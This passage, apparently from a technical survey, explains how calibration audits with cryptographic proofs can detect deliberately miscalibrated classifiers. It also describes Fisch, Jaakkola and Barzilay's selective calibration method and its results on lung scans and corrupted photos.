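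A calibration audit can reveal the manipulation, because the classifier's accuracy is far higher than its confidence. In the loan test, the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and the gap between accuracy and confidence was 0.11 in the confidence range that the training targeted. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor supply reference data and that the lender prove cryptographically that the model's calibration error is below a set limit, without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant in the loan test but over five minutes per image for a large image classifier.

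The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the affected group. It also can't distinguish deliberate miscalibration from accidental miscalibration. A classifier trained with DCM is underconfident on familiar inputs by design, so it might fail the audit. Rabanser and Papernot recommend that institutions also document what happens to the people whose cases a classifier abstains on.

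### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

All these methods abstain when a classifier is likely to be wrong or an input looks unfamiliar. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, argue that a low confidence can be worth reporting if it is accurate. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor would much rather know the 30%. They therefore want a classifier to abstain when its stated probability can't be trusted, whether that probability is high or low. Their goal, selective calibration, is

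P(cancer | stated risk = p, the classifier answers) = p, for every p

Suppose 80% of scans are sharp and have correct stated risks, while the other 20% are blurred and have true risks 0.2 higher than stated. If the classifier abstains on the blurred scans, the stated risks for the remaining scans are correct. If it instead abstains when its confidence is low, it rejects both sharp and blurred scans with stated risks near 0.5. It would still accept a blurred scan with a stated risk of 0.1, although that patient's true risk is 0.3.

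Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to decide which of its predictions to accept. The selector's features include the classifier's confidence and several outlier scores. They distort the training data in many ways to imitate possible shifts, and train the selector to reject inputs whose predicted probabilities don't fit the true labels. Another term in the training objective keeps it from rejecting everything. The developer then sets the selector's threshold on unlabelled data to reach the desired coverage.

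They tested the method on lung scans and on two sets of corrupted photos, with types of corruption that were not in the selector's training data. For the scans, they trained the selector on data from 33 hospitals, varying the mix of hospitals to simulate shifts, and tested it on 1,337 scans from another hospital. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error among the answered inputs was 18% to 25% lower than with typical baselines such as refusing the least confident predictions. Using some outlier scores alone to choose which inputs to refuse made calibration worse than answering every input.

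On the lung scans, abstaining on the least confident predictions excluded a disproportionate number of the patients who went on to develop cancer. Most of the confident predictions were for people at very low risk, so the classifier avoided errors by making no prediction for the patients who most needed an assessment. The selector's abstentions were less skewed toward patients who developed cancer.

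Selective calibration suits a doctor who will act on the probability itself. A hospital that needs a definite label should still reject low-confidence predictions, however well calibrated they are. The method depends on how closely the simulated shifts resemble real ones, and it calibrates risks on average rather than within each group of patients. The simulated shifts all kept the true labels, so the selector had no examples of new classes to learn from.
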